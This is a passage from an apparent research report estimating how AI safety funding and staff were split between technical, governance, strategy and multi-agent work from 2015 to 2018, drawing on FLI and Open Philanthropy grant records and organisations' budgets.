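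Farquhar filed the two strongest multi-agent candidates under strategy, where they make up $0.14m of his $1.50m for 2016. Comparing a multi-agent total with his strategy total therefore requires subtracting that money from strategy first, to avoid counting it twice. The two doubtful candidates, Padova and Cambridge, are in his technical category.

Very few people were involved. Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised that many of the 2015 projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The $0.73m for the four multi-agent projects comes to $0.24m a year over three years, enough for perhaps four students at most.

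### The 2018 awards

FLI narrowed the second competition to AGI. It explained in its call, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), that the field had grown since 2015 but that much of the new money went to short-term problems. Applicants had to show that their work bore directly on AGI or was a necessary step towards making it safe. Project grants would range from about $50,000 to $400,000, and FLI did not offer centre grants this time.

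| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of AI | $276,000 | Governance |
| The Anh Han, Teesside | Safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 | Multi-agent |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Teamwork and moral feedback | $200,000 | Multi-agent |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | Fair cooperation | $150,000 | Multi-agent |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Learning values from groups | $100,000 | Multi-agent |
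| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | Control of a general AI | $276,000 | Single-agent |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Learning human preferences | $250,000 | Single-agent |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Supervising advanced AI | $225,000 | Single-agent |
| Jose Hernandez-Orallo, Cambridge | Generality and risk | $220,000 | Single-agent |
| James Miller, Smith College | Guide to utility functions | $78,289 | Single-agent |

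On this classification, single-agent work received 52% of the money, multi-agent work 34% and governance 14%.

Dafoe's group, which later became a larger team at Oxford, planned to study Chinese AI research and policy thinking, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements about AI, and the properties of AI systems that might affect how states choose to govern them. In his proposal, published in FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, Dafoe wrote that the need for new institutions had so far inspired "very little academic work".

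Han's project, counted here as multi-agent work, could equally be classified as governance. He proposed to model a race between AI developers using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population while others die out. Developers in the model could follow a safety agreement or skip precautions to get ahead. Han wanted to compare rewards with punishments, and pressure from other developers with pressure from an institution, to see which would keep developers to the agreement without slowing useful work more than necessary. Moving his award to governance would raise that category to 25% and lower multi-agent work to 22%.

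Stone's project dealt with "ad hoc teamwork", which means getting agents to cooperate without prior coordination. He planned to put AI agents and people on the same team. The people would give an agent negative feedback when it did something they considered morally bad, and over time it was supposed to develop an "inner-conscience" (the proposal's term). The setting involves several agents, but the moral training consists of people correcting a program, as they might in single-agent research. Without Stone's and Han's projects, the multi-agent share falls to about 12%.

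Tenenbaum's group planned to study and model how people coordinate with unfamiliar partners, because machines that coordinate badly could injure people or damage property. Ermon's group wanted to extend a method for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour to cases where several people or programs influence each other. Both projects are multi-agent work, but neither is mainly about threats or conflict. Among the 2018 awards, only Han's was mainly about rivals who might do harm by trying to beat each other.

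The multi-agent share rose from 11% to 34% because the whole round shrank by more than two-thirds, while multi-agent funding fell only slightly, from about $0.73m to $0.67m. The second round had no policy centre, summer school or conference award to take up part of the money. It also had only ten awards, so reclassifying one of the larger ones changes a share by more than ten percentage points.

Very little of this money was spent before the end of 2018. Under the call, projects could start on 1 September 2018 at the earliest and run for three years. At an even rate, the four multi-agent projects would have spent about $75,000 of their $674,747 by 31 December. The 2015 round therefore funded nearly all the FLI-supported multi-agent work done before 2019.

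### Promises, results and applicants

An abstract describes what researchers hoped to do when they applied, which may differ from what they did. In its 2018 call, FLI warned applicants that it would not fund existing research repackaged to fit the competition. A year and a half into the first round, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about safety projects that in practice continued what the researchers would have done anyway. It also reviewed the first-year reports of eight projects that probably depended on its money, and judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It did not name the projects. A multi-year award in 2015 did not guarantee payment for every year, because FLI issued these awards as a series of one-year grants.

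The calls also influenced who applied. The 2015 call listed verification, validity, security and control under computer science, all of which a researcher can study in a single system. It had no heading for interaction between AI systems, although FLI said the list was very incomplete and that any project to make AI more robust or beneficial was eligible. FLI also wanted research that ordinary science funders would not support. Computer scientists who studied groups of learning agents already had such funders, so some may reasonably have concluded that the competition was not for them.

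FLI's expected split of the money may also have mattered. In 2018 it expected about 70% to go to computer science and related technical fields and 30% to economics, law, policy and similar subjects. Dafoe's, Han's and Miller's awards together come to 29%. FLI said the quality and number of applications would decide the actual split, but a governance researcher who read the call would have known roughly how much money to expect for the field.

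The rejected proposals would help to show whether few groups applied with multi-agent projects or the judges weren't interested in them. Nearly 300 applicants entered the first round and about one in eight won, but Open Philanthropy said in its write-up of the grant that it could not share the unsuccessful proposals. The 11% would be much better evidence of neglect if fifty groups proposed multi-agent projects in 2015 and the panel rejected nearly all of them than if only five did and the panel funded a large share.

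## Open Philanthropy's grant records

Open Philanthropy paid for about a sixth of FLI's first round, but it also gave much larger sums directly to organisations it chose. Its 2017 award to OpenAI was $30m, more than three times the total of both FLI competitions. Like FLI, it published its awards, so anyone can check how it divided its money and recalculate the split using different categories.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Wikipedia, the partners named it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and it began operating independently in 2017. It became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its AI safety grants at $400m in 2025, while the fourteen awards from 2015 to 2018 in the table below total $52.7m.

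### What an entry contains

Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, gives the title, recipient, focus area, amount and date of each award. Awards also have their own pages, which vary widely in length. The page for a small grant may be a few sentences long. For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning, its past disagreements with OpenAI and the questions it would ask before renewing the grant.

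Each entry lists one focus area and one amount, so the database cannot show how a grant was split between several kinds of work. Good Ventures keeps its own records of many of the same grants, including the $30m *OpenAI — General Support*, so combining the two sets would count those grants twice.

In a footnote to his 2020 article, Muehlhauser listed every award that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance. Of the 37 awards, 18 date from before 2019. He estimated how much of each award supported governance: more than 90%, between 35% and 90%, or less than 35%. He called these estimates "just guesses" and said they played no official role in budgeting. Seven of the 18 early awards are in the top band, four in the middle and seven in the bottom.

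### Fourteen awards

The table below sorts awards by Muehlhauser's estimates of their governance share. "Governance" awards are those he put above 90%, and "mixed" awards are those he put lower. The "technical" awards are not on his list, and all of them supported technical researchers or people training to become researchers.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Category |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
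| FLI | 2015 | $1,186,000 | First grants competition | Mixed |
| George Mason University | June 2016 | $277,435 | Robin Hanson's study of AI scenarios | Governance |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | General support | Technical |
| FHI | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support | Mixed |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | General support | Mixed |
| Yale University | 2017 | $299,320 | Global politics of AI | Governance |
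| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support | Technical |
| AI Fellowship | May 2018 | $1,245,000 | Seven doctoral students | Technical |
| FHI | July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy | Mixed |
| University of Oxford | 2018 | $429,770 | Global politics of AI | Governance |
| Wilson Center | 2018 | $400,000 | AI policy seminars | Governance |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | $100,000 | Strategic questions | Mixed |
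| MIRI | 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining programmers | Technical |
| Two AI researchers | 2018 | $159,000 | Scholarships | Technical |
| Total | | $52,742,760 | | |

Governance awards total $1.41m, technical awards $5.80m and mixed awards $45.53m. Because mixed awards make up 86% of the money, any estimate of governance funding depends almost entirely on how one counts them.

The table lists only nine of Muehlhauser's 18 early awards. The missing ones include a 2017 award to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), two awards for Richard Danzig's work at the Center for a New American Security, and one to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The largest missing technical award is the 2016 award to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Berkeley award was worth about $5.6m and the UCLA award about $1.5m, but both figures are unverified, so they appear only in a separate check on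 the results.

### The governance awards

Half of the $1.41m supported Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who also won an FLI award in 2018. Open Philanthropy made two gifts to Yale, totalling $299,320, for his research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money was to pay for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, along with salary, relocation and health insurance costs for Dafoe's work in Oxford. He planned to do part of the research at FHI over the following year, so some of the Yale funding supported work in Oxford.

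The 2018 gift to Oxford continued the same research. Good Ventures lists it as £323,646, or $429,769.52 at the time of conversion, and says that Dafoe would lead the work at FHI. FHI's Governance of AI programme also drew on the general awards to FHI, so the database lists funding for closely related work under Yale, the University of Oxford and FHI.

Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, $400,000 over two years for a series of seminars on AI policy. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, which reproduces the funder's description, says that Open Philanthropy hoped to inform policy decisions and to find and support influential experts. The seminars are governance work in Muehlhauser's sense, but they are closer to education than to research.

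Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, received $277,435 over three years to study how AI might develop. Muehlhauser counted the award as more than 90% governance, but it fits more naturally under strategy because Hanson was to analyse possible futures rather than a particular policy or institution. Without it, the governance total falls to $1.13m.

### The mixed awards

FHI's two awards show how poorly a single label describes a general grant. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) explains that FHI would put £1m of the £1.62m into its reserves and use the rest for new junior staff. FHI's income was irregular, and larger reserves would let it make job offers before it knew whether the next academic grant would come through. The award therefore helped governance researchers, technical researchers and everyone else at FHI, but most of it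 can't be traced to a particular subject. Open Philanthropy also treated the award as covering an earlier grant to hire a biosecurity researcher.

The 2018 award was six times as large and covered an even wider range of work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, its largest parts would let FHI hire for an education and training programme and keep or attract staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The funder did not publish a figure for each part. Muehlhauser's estimate of less than 35% for governance would mean up to $4.3m. If the true share was above 12%, this award provided more money for governance than the four governance awards in the table combined.

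The grant's size is also hard to determine. Open Philanthropy offered up to £13,428,434 over three years but made some of the money conditional on successful hiring. At the exchange rate for the 2018 Oxford gift, the maximum was worth about $17.8m. The table lists $12,250,810, the amount committed after Open Philanthropy had revised the figure five times, in November 2018, June and September 2019, December 2020 and January 2021. An older record at Good Ventures, last updated in September 2019, lists $12,066,810 committed out of a maximum of £13,328,434. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have committed at least $184,000 of the later figure after the cut-off, although the grant's award date is still July 2018.

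Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts, which published Farquhar's estimate, $100,000 over two years to work on strategic questions, and paid it through MIRI. A reader who counts this grant from Open Philanthropy's records as strategy funding and all of MIRI's income as technical funding could count the same $100,000 twice.

The OpenAI award matters far more than any other. According to *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy would give OpenAI $10m a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership in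 response.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in technical AI research. One year's instalment of the $30m grant was about 22 times the $0.45m that Farquhar had estimated for OpenAI's safety researchers in 2016. Unless the safety team grew extraordinarily fast, much of the grant must have supported general AI research rather than governance or alignment.

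Muehlhauser nevertheless put the governance share between 35% and 90%, or $10.5m to $27m. He did not explain this estimate. Perhaps he was thinking of the influence the money bought, since a seat on the board of a leading AI company is a form of governance even if most of the company's staff are building AI systems. That is a reasonable way to judge a donor's aims, but it is much less useful for finding out how many people were doing governance research.

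### The technical awards

Open Philanthropy's largest technical award in the table was $3.75m to MIRI in 2017, to spend over three years. The annual $1.25m was roughly a third of what MIRI expected to spend in 2018. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* explains that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI only $500,000 the year before because it had strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda and found the quality of the research hard to judge. Open Philanthropy therefore did not automatically favour technical alignment work, even when the recipient was one of the two oldest organisations in the field.

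The AI Fellowship supported doctoral students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists seven fellows, chosen from more than 180 applicants. Their interests included provably reliable systems, robots that learn safely and the internal workings of neural networks. The fellows could decide for themselves what research would be most valuable. The $1.245m figure is a five-year estimate because future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain.

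The two smallest technical awards were also for training. MIRI received $150,000 for stipends and guidance to help programmers move into work on AI risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. Another $159,000 supported two researchers during their degrees, which Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)* describes as part of an effort to expand technical AI safety. Some of these people may have later moved into governance, but the funder's 2018 records would still list their awards under the original purpose.

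### Governance's share

The simplest way to handle the mixed awards is to count none, half, or all of each one. The last row of the table below instead uses the lowest and highest shares that each of Muehlhauser's bands allows.

| Treatment of mixed awards | All fourteen awards | Without OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| None of the money is governance | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Half is governance | 46% | 40% |
| All of it is governance | 89% | 74% |
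| Muehlhauser's bands | 22–64% | 6–30% |

In the first row, governance awards make up $1.41m of the $52.74m total, or $1.41m of $22.74m without OpenAI. Removing the $30m OpenAI award more than doubles governance's share in this row, because none of the award was counted as governance. Removing it lowers the share in the next two rows, where part or all of it was counted as governance.

Splitting mixed awards in half overstates governance funding in FHI's case. It assigns $6.1m of the 2018 award to governance, well above the $4.3m that Muehlhauser's estimate allows. Counting mixed awards whole overstates it further, because that includes FHI's biosecurity research. Leaving them out understates it, because the funder singled out FHI's governance programme as one of the main beneficiaries.

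The range of 6% to 30% is probably the most useful of these results. It excludes OpenAI, whose grant paid for a great deal of non-safety work, and relies for the other grants on the judgment of someone with inside knowledge of them. The 2018 FHI award accounts for about three-quarters of the range's width, so an FHI budget broken down by programme would narrow the range more than records of a dozen small grants would.

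Adding the unverified Berkeley and UCLA amounts changes this range slightly, to between 9% and 28%. They have a larger effect on the strictest count. With OpenAI excluded, they raise governance awards from 6% of the total to 10%, because the UCLA award alone is larger than the four in the table combined. Including the omitted technical awards to other university groups would lower the percentages again.

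If each award counts in full toward its main subject, governance received 28% of FLI's first round and 6% of Open Philanthropy's funding, excluding OpenAI. But most of FLI's 28% went to FHI's Strategic AI Research Centre, all of which counted as governance. Counting all of FHI's 2018 award as governance too would raise Open Philanthropy's share to 60%. The gap between the two funders is therefore very little evidence about their priorities, because it depends on how one classifies FHI, the Oxford institute they both funded.

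### No award for multi-agent safety

None of the fourteen awards had multi-agent safety as its stated purpose. Hanson's came closest. Open Philanthropy wrote that he would focus on multipolar scenarios, in which no single actor controls advanced AI, and in particular on those where people develop AI by steadily accumulating separate pieces of software. His task was to work out what such a world might be like, and Open Philanthropy hoped he would write a book about it. The description did not mention preventing AI systems from threatening or fighting each other. The purpose field of Good Ventures' *George Mason University — Research into Future AI Scenarios* mentions only "potential future artificial intelligence scenarios", so someone who searched the short entries for multi-agent work would miss the award.

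Noam Brown, one of the AI fellows, worked directly on interacting agents. He used game theory to build systems that reason strategically when they cannot see everything their opponents know, and his program Libratus was the first to defeat top human players at no-limit poker. This is multi-agent research, but winning at poker differs from preventing harm between AI systems. The fellowship page does not list any safety application of his work as a reason Open Philanthropy chose him.

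A generous count could include Hanson's award and one-seventh of the fellowship (about $178,000), for a total of $455,000. That is 0.9% of the money in the fourteen awards, or 2% without OpenAI. The count could also include Dafoe's two awards on global politics, since multi-agent safety also covers conflict among the people and states that deploy AI. That would bring the total to $1.18m, or 5% without OpenAI, but more than half of the governance awards would then be counted as multi-agent safety.

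None of these grants was specifically for multi-agent work, but grantees could have spent general support on it. MIRI, for example, had already published research on cooperation between programs and was free to spend Open Philanthropy's money on more of it.

### Dates, labels and missing donors

Many of these awards ran well past 2018. If spending was even over each award's term, FHI had spent about $2m of its three-year, $12.25m award from July 2018 by the end of that December. The AI fellows had spent about $83,000 of their $1.245m, assuming their five years began in September. OpenAI had spent about $18.3m, since 22 of its award's 36 months had passed. OpenAI, which already dominates the table of awards, would therefore have an even larger share of spending.

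A search limited to Open Philanthropy's AI focus area would miss FHI's 2018 award, which Open Philanthropy filed under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Without that award and OpenAI's, the governance share is 13% if none of the money in mixed awards counts as governance, 29% if half of it does and 45% if all of it does. This range is much narrower than 6% to 74%, but only because it leaves out the largest uncertain award.

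Open Philanthropy has also changed its labels. In 2018 it called the area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but Longterm Wiki now lists that year's awards under "Navigating Transformative AI". Someone comparing an old download with a new one could mistake the new name for a change of priorities. Anyone counting the grants should therefore note the date they copied each record as well as the date of the award.

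Open Philanthropy's database does not include money from other donors. FHI, the main centre for strategy research, told Open Philanthropy in 2017 that its income and spending were each around £1m a year and that most of its funding came from academic grants. Its funders included the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, FLI and several individuals. The database also omits gifts from Musk and from the cryptocurrency donors who supported MIRI.

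Third-party databases can fill some of these gaps. The Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik created, combines public records from many donors, so a reader can look up a recipient without visiting each funder's site. Such databases still depend on what donors disclose, and they tend to repeat the donor's description of a grant even when it is vague.

### One month after the cut-off

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55m for the first five years of a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the funder's description, as reproduced in the directory Granted AI, CSET would begin with the connection between security and AI and would advise the US government. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Muehlhauser classed the award as more than 90% governance, his top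 band.

This award is larger than all fourteen in the table combined and 39 times the size of the four governance awards. Moving the cut-off by a month would change the governance share as follows.

| Treatment of mixed awards | To December 2018 | To January 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None of the money is governance | 2.7% | 52% |
| Half is governance | 46% | 73% |
| All of it is governance | 89% | 95% |

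On the strictest count, governance rises from a negligible share of Open Philanthropy's awards to a majority in a single month. A $55m grant takes time to arrange, so Open Philanthropy was probably planning this one during 2018, and readers interested in the funder's intentions have good reason to consider it. However, the grant did not increase the money governance researchers had to spend before 2019.

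## What governance and strategy organisations reported

FLI and Open Philanthropy both gave FHI large sums, but their records do not show how many people FHI employed with the money or what those people worked on. Figures from FHI and its smaller peers help answer both questions, but they are incomplete, and many of the budgets come from one outsider who asked for them.

An anonymous donor published a long comparison of AI safety organisations at the end of 2016, 2017 and 2018. He read the papers each organisation had produced that year, compared them with its budget, and decided where to give. Some organisations had published their budgets, and others sent him figures privately, in varying detail. For the 2018 review, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) gave him detailed accounts, while Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gave him only very rough numbers.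 He also showed drafts to several organisations, giving them a chance to correct mistakes.

FHI, the largest of the strategy organisations, has the least complete record in his reviews. It told him what it spent in 2016 but could not give a 2015 figure because a staff member was away. In 2017 it asked not to be included, and in 2018 it did not answer his emails about donations.

His budget figures are more useful than his verdicts on value for money. He judged organisations almost entirely by their papers, but governance organisations spend much of their time on work that doesn't produce any. In May 2018, for example, CSER helped to run one of the four tracks at a United Nations summit on AI. He also doubted that lobbying governments would help, because it might turn AI researchers against safety. He had ties to the field himself, as a former MIRI intern who had once applied for a job at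 FHI.

He made at least one sizeable mistake. He gave the maximum of FHI's 2018 award as $13.4m, but Open Philanthropy had listed it as £13.4m, so his figure was more than $4m too low.

### Annual reports, fundraising posts and tax filings

Annual reports are the best source for who worked on what. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists researchers under technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and macrostrategy. FHI put its size at around 24 people, including support staff and research associates, some of whom had their main jobs elsewhere. FHI also reported raising £1.4m in new pledges but didn't report its spending. It told the reviewer that it spent £1.1m that year, so using the pledges as a budget would overstate its spending by 27%.

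In its own report for 2018, FHI's Governance of AI Program (GovAI) gave its staff numbers and thanked its funders but did not publish a budget. It put the Open Philanthropy award at £13.3m, but that money was for the whole of FHI.

Adding up the publications listed in annual reports can also count the same work more than once, in different years. A survey asking AI researchers when machines would outperform people had authors from AI Impacts, FHI and GovAI. FHI reported it in its review of 2016, the anonymous reviewer called it AI Impacts' main achievement of 2017, and GovAI listed it among its research for 2018.

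Fundraising posts usually contain more financial detail, since the organisation has to explain why it needs more money, but many of the figures are forecasts. In its 2017 appeal, MIRI estimated that it would spend $1.9m that year and $2.8m in 2018. A year later, it revised the 2017 figure to $2.1m and expected to spend about $3.5m in 2018, a quarter more than it had forecast. These revisions raised the implied growth in spending from 47% to 67%. MIRI's forecasts for 2019 left out the cost of moving to new offices, which it expected to be very large.

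Tax filings are less exposed to this problem because they cover years that have already ended. Most US charities above a modest size must file a public return, Form 990, with their income, spending, assets and leaders' pay. They must also report their number of employees, but this figure includes everyone who was on the payroll during the year, however briefly, and excludes contractors. Charities also report spending on their three largest programmes, but they define the programmes themselves, so they can combine governance and technical research under one heading.

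These filings would help most with MIRI, because FHI, CSER and CHAI belonged to universities and did not file separate returns. MIRI's tax return probably includes spending by AI Impacts, an independent group that operated inside MIRI and whose money MIRI handled. MIRI's fundraising posts do not have this problem, at least for income, because MIRI excluded gifts earmarked for AI Impacts from the totals it reported.

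Academic histories of the field give few figures for funding or staffing before 2019. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a community that focused mainly on technical research until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and then moved a large part of its effort into policy. This is relevant to the charge of neglect, but they give no budgets or staff numbers from before 2019 to support it. The only sums they mention from those years are Musk's $10m for FLI, Open Philanthropy's $30m for OpenAI, and $1bn for OpenAI from Musk and others, which they call a donation although the backers had only pledged it. Some of their dates are also unreliable. They say the Future of Humanity Institute was founded in 2003, while the institute's own *FHI Final Report* gives 2005. Their account is reasonable evidence of how scholars now see the period, but not of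 how much money was spent or how many people worked in the field.

### Budgets and staff, 2015 to 2018

In the table below, "good" means the organisation published the figure itself, "fair" means the figure is an estimate or the organisation gave it to someone else, and "poor" means the source called the figure very rough or the figure is for another year. A dash means no reliable figure is available.

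| Organisation | Year | Spending or budget | Staff | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2016 | £1.1m ($1.4m) | About 24, with associates and support staff | Money: the reviewer; staff: Future of Humanity Institute | Fair; good |
| FHI | 2017 | About £1m | – | FHI, to Open Philanthropy | Fair |
| GovAI, within FHI | 2018 | – | 5 researchers, 1.5 FTE project managers | GovAI | Good |
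| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2015 | $98,000 | – | The reviewer | Fair |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2016 | $170,000 | – | The reviewer | Fair |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2017 | $117,000 | – | The reviewer | Fair |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2018 | $140,000 | 1 full-time researcher, others part-time | The reviewer | Fair |
| CSER | 2017 | £750,000 ($1.0m) | – | The reviewer | Fair |
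| CSER | 2018 | About $1m | – | The reviewer | Poor |
| AI Impacts | 2017 | $60,000 | – | The reviewer | Fair |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | $90,000 | 2 part-time | The reviewer | Fair |
| MIRI | 2015 | $1.65m | – | MIRI's 2016 appeal | Good |
| MIRI | 2016 | $1.75m | – | MIRI's 2016 appeal | Fair |
| MIRI | 2017 | $2.1m | – | MIRI | Good |
| MIRI | 2018 | $3.5m | – | MIRI | Fair |
| CHAI | 2019 | About $3m, planned | – | The reviewer | Poor guide to 2018 |

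OpenAI had some policy staff by 2018, but the table omits it because there is no reliable number. The table also omits the Foundational Research Institute, whose work was closer to multi-agent safety.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) spent $0.17m in 2016. Its budget rose that year and fell again in 2017, apparently because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended. Most of its staff worked part-time, and it hoped to raise $1.5m over three years so that its three main people could work full-time. Farquhar's $1.50m estimate of strategy spending included only GCRI's FLI grant, about $0.04m for 2016, so the omission lowered his total by at most $0.13m.

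Of the nine GCRI papers that the reviewer discussed in 2018, three were about AI and the rest covered other dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology. If GCRI spent the same amount on each paper, AI received about $47,000 of the $140,000. This is a rough estimate at best, because some papers take much more work than others.

CSER's budget was seven to nine times GCRI's. The reviewer estimated that a bit less than half of it went to AI risk in 2017, which would be somewhat under $0.5m. CSER did more strategy than technical research, so most of that money probably went to governance and strategy. CSER also helped win £10m from the Leverhulme Trust for a second Cambridge centre, on the future of intelligence. That grant is not in CSER's budget, and FHI won part of it, so it would be easy to credit to the wrong organisation or count twice.

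The reviewer thought CSER and GCRI were fairly comparable because both studied several kinds of risk and mainly wrote about strategy. In 2018 he wrote that GCRI's total output was not clearly smaller than CSER's, although its budget was much smaller. He discussed nine papers from GCRI and eight items from CSER, one of which was an add-on for a computer game. Divided by these counts, their budgets come to about $16,000 per item for GCRI and $125,000 for CSER. The comparison is unfair to CSER because he listed many of its joint papers separately and did not count its work with governments. Even so, it shows that some published strategy research needed little money.

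AI Impacts, which was smaller still, studied questions such as when AI might match human abilities and whether progress would come in sudden jumps. These are questions of strategy rather than governance because none of them is about a law, policy or institution. Its two part-time employees cost about $90,000 in 2018, and it planned to spend four times as much in 2019.

Spending is also a poor measure of groups that relied on volunteers. By the end of 2016, Carrick Flynn of FHI and Allan Dafoe of Yale had set up a research group on the global politics of AI, with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Farquhar guessed that the group at Yale cost $20,000 that year. If this was the same group, it cost less than $500 per person. These people presumably gave it very different amounts of time, so counting them all as staff would be at least as misleading as using the budget.

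### What FHI's researchers worked on

Farquhar's estimate left open how much of FHI's work was AI strategy. Readers can check this in FHI's 2016 review, which describes what most of the researchers did. The review names sixteen people who were apparently researchers, research managers or research associates there at the end of the year. That count excludes interns, visitors, volunteers, operations staff, people who had left, and a few whose role at FHI is unclear.

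| People | Examples of their work in 2016 | Possible categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong, Owain Evans, Jan Leike | AI systems that people can safely interrupt; how such systems learn | Technical safety |
| Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn, Allan Dafoe | AI policy and global politics | Governance |
| Piers Millett | Policy on biological risks | Biosecurity |
| William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves | Planning an institute to study how to do the most good | Macrostrategy |
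| Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Katja Grace, Robin Hanson | AI strategy, forecasts and the long-run future | Governance or macrostrategy |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Evidence to Parliament on AI; insurance for dangerous virus research | Governance, biosecurity or macrostrategy |
| Anders Sandberg | Brain implants as an aid to AI safety; the energy use of AI; extraterrestrial life | Technical safety, governance or macrostrategy |
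| Eric Drexler | Safe self-improvement in AI; biological engineering; manufacturing at the atomic scale | Technical safety, biosecurity or macrostrategy |

Nine of the sixteen each fit only one category, and the other seven could go in two or three. Toby Ord, for example, drafted a paper on what AI developers could learn from the history of the atomic bomb and began preparing a book about existential risk in general. Robin Hanson's book that year, which imagined a world run by computer copies of human brains, looks like macrostrategy, but Muehlhauser counted Hanson's research on AI scenarios as governance.

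Each category's minimum excludes all seven people, and its maximum includes those of the seven who could belong to it. The last column divides each of the seven equally among the categories that person could belong to.

| Category | Fewest | Most | Equal split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Governance | 3 (19%) | 9 (56%) | 5.7 (35%) |
| Technical safety | 3 (19%) | 5 (31%) | 3.7 (23%) |
| Biosecurity | 1 (6%) | 3 (19%) | 1.7 (10%) |
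| Macrostrategy | 2 (13%) | 9 (56%) | 5.0 (31%) |

If every person cost the same, governance accounted for between £0.21m and £0.62m of FHI's £1.1m. But costs varied, and FHI probably paid four associates (Dafoe, Grace, Hanson and Leike) little or nothing by the end of the year. Without them, two to six of the remaining twelve people worked on governance, which gives £0.18m to £0.55m. The range changes little because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from a few senior researchers who worked on several subjects.

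The list also suggests that Farquhar put too much of FHI's spending under strategy. For 2016, he entered $0.70m for its macrostrategy and $0.50m for the Strategic AI Research Centre, which together equal 87% of the spending FHI reported to the reviewer. But only 50% to 75% of the twelve people on the list, excluding associates, worked on governance or macrostrategy. Some of the centre's money went to Cambridge, which may explain part of the gap. If it explains none of it, his 2016 strategy total should be about $1.0m to $1.3m instead of $1.5m, and strategy's share of the field should be 15% to 20% instead of 23%.

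Even the lower figures include some work that had little to do with AI. MacAskill and Greaves were planning a general research institute, and Sandberg's papers included one on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. However, several people under macrostrategy spent a good part of their time on AI. Bostrom's main papers that year were about openness in AI development and policy for superintelligent machines. The strictest definition of strategy excludes the whole macrostrategy budget and therefore undercounts AI work.

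### Governance beside technical research

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) planned to focus more on AI strategy in 2017 and said it was recruiting an international relations specialist from a leading American university. It launched the Governance of AI Program in the last quarter of that year, according to a news update on its *AI Safety Research Fellow* page. By the end of 2018, the programme had five full-time researchers and the equivalent of one and a half project managers.

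At the end of 2016, only Brundage and Flynn were clearly FHI staff working on governance. Over the next two years the number roughly tripled to 6.5, though part of the increase may reflect a change in Dafoe's role rather than a new hire. He had been an associate in 2016 but now directed the programme, and he may have been one of the five full-time researchers. If he is counted in both years, the staff slightly more than doubled, from three to 6.5. MIRI, the largest technical non-profit, doubled its spending over the same period, so FHI's governance staff grew at least as fast.

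The level of funding is harder to compare because GovAI published no budget. FHI's £1.1m in 2016 was about £46,000 per person across its 24 people, or £55,000 without the four associates. At those rates, GovAI's 6.5 FTE would have cost about $0.4m to $0.5m in 2018. This estimate ignores pay rises and assumes governance researchers cost as much as the average person at FHI.

| Organisation | Share of work counted | Estimate for 2018 |
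|---|---|---:|
| GovAI | All | $0.4m–$0.5m |
| CSER | Somewhat under half | $0.4m–$0.5m |
| AI Impacts | All | $0.09m |
| GCRI | One-third | $0.05m |
| Total | | $0.9m–$1.1m |

MIRI alone spent three to four times this total. Adding four senior FHI researchers outside GovAI (Bostrom, Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg) full-time at the same cost per head, a generous assumption, would bring the total to between $1.2m and $1.4m. MIRI would still have spent at least two and a half times as much. Including CHAI's spending alongside MIRI's would widen the gap again, although CHAI's 2018 spending can't be determined from its $3m plan for 2019.

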